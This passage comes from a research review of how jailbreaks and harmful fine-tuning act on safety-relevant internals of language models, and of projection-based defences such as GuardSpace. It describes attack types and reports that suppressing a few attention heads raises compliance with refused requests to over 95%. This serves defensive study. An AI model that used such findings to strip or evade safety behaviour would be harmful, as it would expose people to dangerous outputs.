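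In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Successful attacks suppressed certain vulnerable heads in early layers, while other heads in the middle layers kept contributing to the refusal direction. Intervening on just eight of the vulnerable heads raised the success rate on requests that the model normally refused from 0% to over 95%. Suppressing these heads is therefore enough to cause compliance, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

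Yin and colleagues also selected only successful attacks. From roughly 10,000 attempts, they kept 378 for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3, all cases in which the model refused the original request but complied with the attacked version. This selection should have made a refusal-related signal harder to find, because successful attacks ought to look safe to the model, yet these attacks still produced a strong one in the middle layers. A better reason for caution is that the persistent heads responded even more strongly to the wording of the attack templates, so some of the signal may be a reaction to suspicious phrasing rather than to the harmful request.

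Jain and colleagues analysed only the MLP layers, so attention is worth examining too. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that jailbreaks weaken the attention heads most important for safety in Llama 2, and that different attacks weaken different heads.

The attacks also differ in which signal they lower. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under three kinds of attack. Giving the model a persona lowered refusal but left harmfulness high. Rewriting the request lowered harmfulness but raised refusal. Disguising the request as code lowered both, so that it clustered with benign prompts, as Jain and colleagues' account would predict. During the first 32 tokens of the reply, both signals recovered strongly for personas and rewriting, but only moderately for code.

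The rewriting result is hard to explain if a single refusal direction decides the outcome, because these attacks succeeded with that direction active. Refusal may depend on more than that one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several refusal directions that work independently of one another.

Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both directions together on harmful inputs, so that an attack would have to suppress both. Average attack success fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen. The disguised-code attack fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama, as expected if there is little harm signal to couple with refusal. The averages are weaker evidence for the theory, because ordinary DPO brought Llama's average down further, to 6.7%. The clearest benefit of coupling over DPO on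 Llama was fewer false refusals. In one test, the coupled model refused 3.5% of the harmless prompts, compared with 48.8% for the DPO model.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring at different tokens. Jain and colleagues measured the input's response to $\Delta W$ where the small model begins its output, which corresponds to the end of the input in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Zhao's team also found accepted harmful requests near accepted harmless ones at that position, but harmfulness could still be distinguished at the end of the instruction. The artificial language doesn't separate these two positions, because the request ends and the answer starts at the same token position.

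The small model's training also did not require a separate harmfulness signal. In that training, "unsafe" meant only "answer with *a*", so the distinction serves no other purpose once the model stops refusing.

The attacks also differ. A persona adds text around a request without changing its wording, whereas mixed operands and unseen operators alter the request itself. Of the attacks Chua and colleagues tested, code disguise is the closest to an unseen operator, and it is also the one that made harmful prompts look benign.

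Some disagreement remains even among studies of full-size models. *JailbreakLens* (2024) concludes, partly from work on Llama-2-7B, that jailbreaks succeed mainly by making the model represent harmful prompts as safe, though to varying degrees in the deeper layers. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models it examined, most in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. But the jailbreaks that lowered the signal most were not the most successful, so lowering it can't be the only way jailbreaks work.

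These signals may not measure harmfulness itself. Researchers often look for harmfulness with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that such probes scored above 98% on data like their training data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other data, probably because they had learned superficial patterns in the text. A harmfulness direction is a similarly simple readout and could have the same fault. This is less likely for Chowdhury and colleagues, who used matched pairs that control for topic and form, and for Zhao and colleagues, who changed the model's stated judgement on a question about harm.

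A signal's location can also depend on chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a search for a single combination of layer and token position that would yield a usable refusal direction in all twelve models tested. These came from three base models that shared a training recipe, each post-trained with four random seeds. The best combination passed the filters in only five of the twelve models.

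The small model could still help show whether a jailbreak stops it from recognizing an unsafe request or only stops it from refusing. Researchers could add an operator for labelling requests as safe or unsafe instead of translating them, and train the model to use it on ordinary requests. If the model then translated a mixed operand but still labelled it unsafe, the jailbreak would have blocked the refusal without removing the model's distinction between safe and unsafe requests.

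## Does the finding hold in full-size models, and can the geometry protect safety training?

Jain and colleagues repeated some of their measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, which have more than two thousand times as many weights as the small models. They wrote about 50 prompts by hand and used GPT-4 to expand the set to 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. They took 100 of these for evaluation. Each prompt pairs an operator with an operand, as in the artificial language.

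### The evidence from Llama

For each model, the team compared the pretrained version with the public chat version. Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat models, but not in pretrained Llama-2. This suggests that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the clusters, because most of the unsafe examples in the paper contain a suspicious verb, such as "hijack", "steal" or "poison", and the pretrained model processed the same words without separating the two groups. It is less clear what the clusters represent. They could reflect the chat model's decision to refuse one group and answer the other, since Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of an input cluster by that decision.

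For Llama-2, the team also examined $\Delta W$ in all 32 blocks. Most of its output directions lay largely outside the column space of the original weights. Safety fine-tuning also changed the direction of activations more for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, and the difference grew in deeper blocks.

The $\Delta W$ result is hard to interpret. No instruction-only Llama-2 was available, so Jain et al. subtracted the pretrained weights from the chat weights. The difference includes everything the model learned about following instructions, holding a conversation and refusing requests. In the small models, the best evidence was that ordinary fine-tuning scored lower than safety fine-tuning, but the paper reports no such control for Llama. The chance level is also high. Llama-2's first MLP matrix has 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, so a random direction would score about $\sqrt{6912/11008}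 \approx 0.79$, and the 99% rule can only raise that score.

The activation angles are better evidence, since safe and unsafe prompts pass through the same layers. But any training that changes a model's answers to unsafe prompts more than its other answers would probably also rotate the activations for unsafe prompts more. The angles are therefore evidence of a selective change, but they don't show that unused output directions cause the refusals.

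Jain et al. measured how $\Delta W$ responds to jailbreaks only in small models, not in Llama or any other full-size model. The paper includes conversations in which jailbreaks succeed against Llama-2 70B chat, for instance when the user translates "design a bomb" into Kannada, but these only illustrate the types of attack.

### Do the update's directions belong to safety?

If an alignment update contains a distinct safety mechanism, the update's main directions should matter more for safety than for other skills. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They began with the weight difference $\Delta W$ between each aligned model and its pretrained base. Jain and colleagues examined the same $\Delta W$ for Llama-2 7B.

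The researchers then fine-tuned each aligned model again, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Call the resulting update $\Delta_T$. They put the alignment update's top $k$ output directions into the columns of a matrix $U_k$ and kept only the part of the new update that lies along them:

$$P_k\,\Delta_T, \qquad P_k = U_k U_k^\top.$$

They added this part to the aligned model, then measured its mathematical skill by its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and its harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini rate its responses to harmful prompts from 1 to 5. As a control, they repeated the procedure with directions drawn at random from the same alignment update. The table shows the results for three of the models, with a quarter of the directions kept.

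| Model and measure | Before | Random quarter | Top quarter | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, accuracy | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2 7B, accuracy | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Llama-2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

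Measured by squared size, the top directions contained no larger a share of either update than random directions did. But the share they contained had more effect, making the models better at mathematics after useful training and more harmful after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training of any kind is effective in these directions, and that they are not specific to safety.

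That conclusion fits Qwen-2.5 1.5B better than Llama-2 7B. In Qwen, the top quarter produced 43% of the full accuracy gain and 46% of the full rise in harmfulness, while the random quarter produced about 20% of each. In Llama-2, the top quarter produced 40% of the accuracy gain and 36% of the rise in harmfulness, while the random quarter produced 30% and 10%. Llama-2's accuracy rose by only ten percentage points in total, so rounding makes the comparison rough, but the alignment directions in that model may have been more closely tied to harmfulness than to mathematics.

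The researchers also fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Deleting this part reduced accuracy more than deleting random directions did, and it reduced harmfulness no faster. The pattern was the same when they edited one layer at a time, and in a Llama model they had safety-tuned with DPO.

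Perhaps safety has directions of its own that these tests missed. To look for them, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates with one another. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the main output directions of two updates, $k_1$ and $k_2$ in number, their overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}.$$

This overlap is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when one set's span contains the other's. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions, so their updates should overlap heavily if they share a safety region. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most.

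Those two updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training recipe, which may explain some of their similarity. But that can't explain why, in the safety-tuned models the researchers made by training pretrained ones on harmless answers, the later mathematics update overlapped more with the safety update than the later harmful update did. Similarly, the update from the DPO run with swapped preferences closely resembled a real one, although the model had learned no preference.

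### What the objection reaches

Ponkshe and colleagues cite the null-space finding but do not test it, and their results don't contradict most of it. Jain and colleagues compared an update with the old weights, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates with each other. The projections also act on output directions, so they don't test which inputs trigger the update. An update can respond almost entirely to unsafe inputs and still produce output in directions that mathematics training also uses.

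An experiment on activations comes closer to contradicting the finding. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one mathematical and two harmful, through the models. The main activation directions of the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those of the mathematics set. But sets of activations can share directions and still form separate clusters. For example, points scattered around $(1, 0)$ and points scattered around $(0, 1)$ can each span the whole plane, giving an overlap of 1, and still form two distinct groups.

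The results do count against treating Llama-2's $\Delta W$ as a safety mechanism, since its main directions also help the model learn mathematics. They also make it less likely that any region of the weights contains only safety. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a refusal direction can control a particular model's behaviour, but they deny that this gives developers a stable region to protect while the rest of the model learns.

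### A different null space, used as a defence

Developers would like such a region because fine-tuning a chat model, even on harmless data, can weaken its refusals. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called GuardSpace. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product $BA$ of two thin trainable matrices.

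Zhang and colleagues run harmful prompts through the aligned model and collect the vectors that enter each layer as the columns of a matrix $X$. They then compute $C = XX^\top$ and look for eigenvectors $q$ with eigenvalue zero. For such a vector,

$$\|q^\top X\|^2 = q^\top C q = 0,$$

so $q$ is at right angles to every activation in the harmful set. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat{Q}$, the projector $P = \hat{Q}\hat{Q}^\top$ satisfies $PX = 0$. GuardSpace applies $P$ to a layer's input before the trainable matrices act on it. If those matrices start at $B_0$ and $A_0$, the frozen part becomes $W' = W - B_0A_0P$, which leaves the layer's initial behaviour unchanged. Whatever values $B$ and $A$ reach in training,

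$$(W' + BAP)X = WX.$$

The layer's output on the harmful set therefore stays the same. If every trained layer has its own projector, each layer also passes unchanged activations to the next, so the whole model's output on that set stays the same.

In the three-coordinate example, the unsafe input is $(0, 1)$, so $P$ keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second. Later training can change the output for the safe input $(1, 0)$ but not for the unsafe one. It can also change the output for the jailbreak $(0.95, 0.31)$, because $P$ turns that input into $(0.95, 0)$.

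The null space here contains input directions that harmful prompts don't use, whereas Jain and colleagues' left null space contains output directions that the old weights couldn't produce. The two ideas are reasonably compatible. If refusals depend on how the weights respond to unsafe inputs, preventing later updates from changing that response should help. But GuardSpace could work even if safety training had never used a new output direction, so its success is not evidence for the earlier finding. Philip Torr is an author of both papers, but the GuardSpace paper does not cite the earlier one. GuardSpace's null-space condition comes from research on continual learning and model editing.

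The guarantee is probably only approximate in practice. Zhang and colleagues build the projector from 520 prompts, each with many tokens, and most activations in Llama-2 7B have only 4,096 numbers. The harmful activations could easily extend at least slightly in every direction, in which case no eigenvalue would be exactly zero.

### Results, and the objection again

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 900 GSM8K problems and 100 harmful examples. They compared GuardSpace with several defences, including Safe LoRA and AsFT, which use the difference between aligned and pretrained weights to constrain or correct training. They also tested GuardSpace without its projector and without its starting values, which come from the components of $W$ that matter least on harmful prompts. The table shows the share of responses to new malicious prompts that a moderation classifier marked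 unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe responses | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| AsFT | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace without projector | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| GuardSpace without special starting values | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

These results support part of Ponkshe and colleagues' objection. The defences that rely on the alignment update left more unsafe responses than GuardSpace did. Within GuardSpace, dividing the weights into safety-relevant and safety-irrelevant components gave almost no protection without the projector. Most of the protection came from the projector, which doesn't require safety to have its own region of the weights.

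Ponkshe and colleagues also conclude more broadly that projection defences are unlikely to reduce harmfulness without a comparable loss of usefulness. GuardSpace is a counterexample, at least on this task. Harmful and mathematical prompts may share their main activation directions, but a low-rank update can use the directions that harmful prompts leave free. The update might have less room if the new task used inputs resembling harmful prompts, such as questions about toxicology or computer security. The projector also needs enough harmful prompts. With 120, the unsafe share was 24.8%, and with more than 220 it settled at 4% to 6%.

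Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, cite Ponkshe and colleagues as a reason to constrain activations as well as weights. To first order, and leaving out the nonlinearity, fine-tuning changes a layer's output by

$$W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0,$$

where $W_0$ and $h_0$ are the original weights and input. A projector can remove the second term, but the first remains if the input itself has changed. This is a real problem for unfamiliar prompts, and for models in which some trained layers have no projector. It is not a problem for the reference prompts if every trained layer has one, because then $\Delta h$ is zero.

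Their method uses nearly the same projector as GuardSpace, but keeps eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a small threshold. It also penalizes changes in features linked to refusal. To find these features, Peng and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a few active features from a large set. Averaged over three tasks, the share of unsafe responses in Llama-2-7B was 10.8% with the method, compared with 52.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy. In Mistral-7B, the share was 24.2%, compared with 64.5%. The protection weakened at a more aggressive learning rate of $10^{-4}$, where 68% of responses were unsafe, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

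### When the person training the model is the attacker

Both defences assume that whoever fine-tunes the model wants to keep it safe. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, consider an attacker who downloads a model and trains it on harmful examples. They say null-space theory inspired their defence, which adds a fixed layer after the last transformer block. The layer turns an activation $h$, written as a row vector, into $(hWh^\top)h$. They build $W$ from directions that a set of harmful examples doesn't use, so $hW = 0$ for those examples. Every term in the layer's gradient is then zero, so training on those examples doesn't change the earlier weights. An inverse function after the layer restores $h$, so the model's answers stay the same.

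By the chain rule, a function followed by its inverse has the gradient of the identity, so the pair should let the training signal through wherever the inverse exists. Huang and colleagues instead block the gradient with an explicit gate whenever $\|hW\|/\|h\|$ is at or below a threshold, using the null space as the test for harmful examples.

Without a defence, training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from JailbreakBench raised the attack success rate from 1% to 74%, but with the gate it stayed at 1%. However, the same 100 examples were used to build the gate, with a threshold chosen to block all of them, so the attack had almost nothing left to train on. On a harder dataset, an equally strict threshold also blocked 21% of safe examples for Qwen3-14B and 31% for the Llama model. The defence also depends on the attacker not being able to remove the gate easily.

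### Geometry and behaviour can come apart

These defences try to preserve safe behaviour by preserving internal quantities, which works only if the two stay linked. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) found a case where they did not. They fine-tuned guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems, on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples. In WildGuard, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 35% to 5%, while a measure of the separation between harmful and benign activations rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, so refusals fell from seven to one. Still, the result suggests that a model can keep harmful and benign activations separate and yet fail to refuse harmful prompts.

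In another guard model, Granite Guardian, refusals fell from 85% to zero and the separation between harmful and benign prompts disappeared. Penalizing movement along the directions that distinguish the two kinds of prompt brought refusals back to 75%. But the damaged model's answers were incoherent rather than harmful, so the penalty may have preserved the model's general ability to respond as well as its safety.
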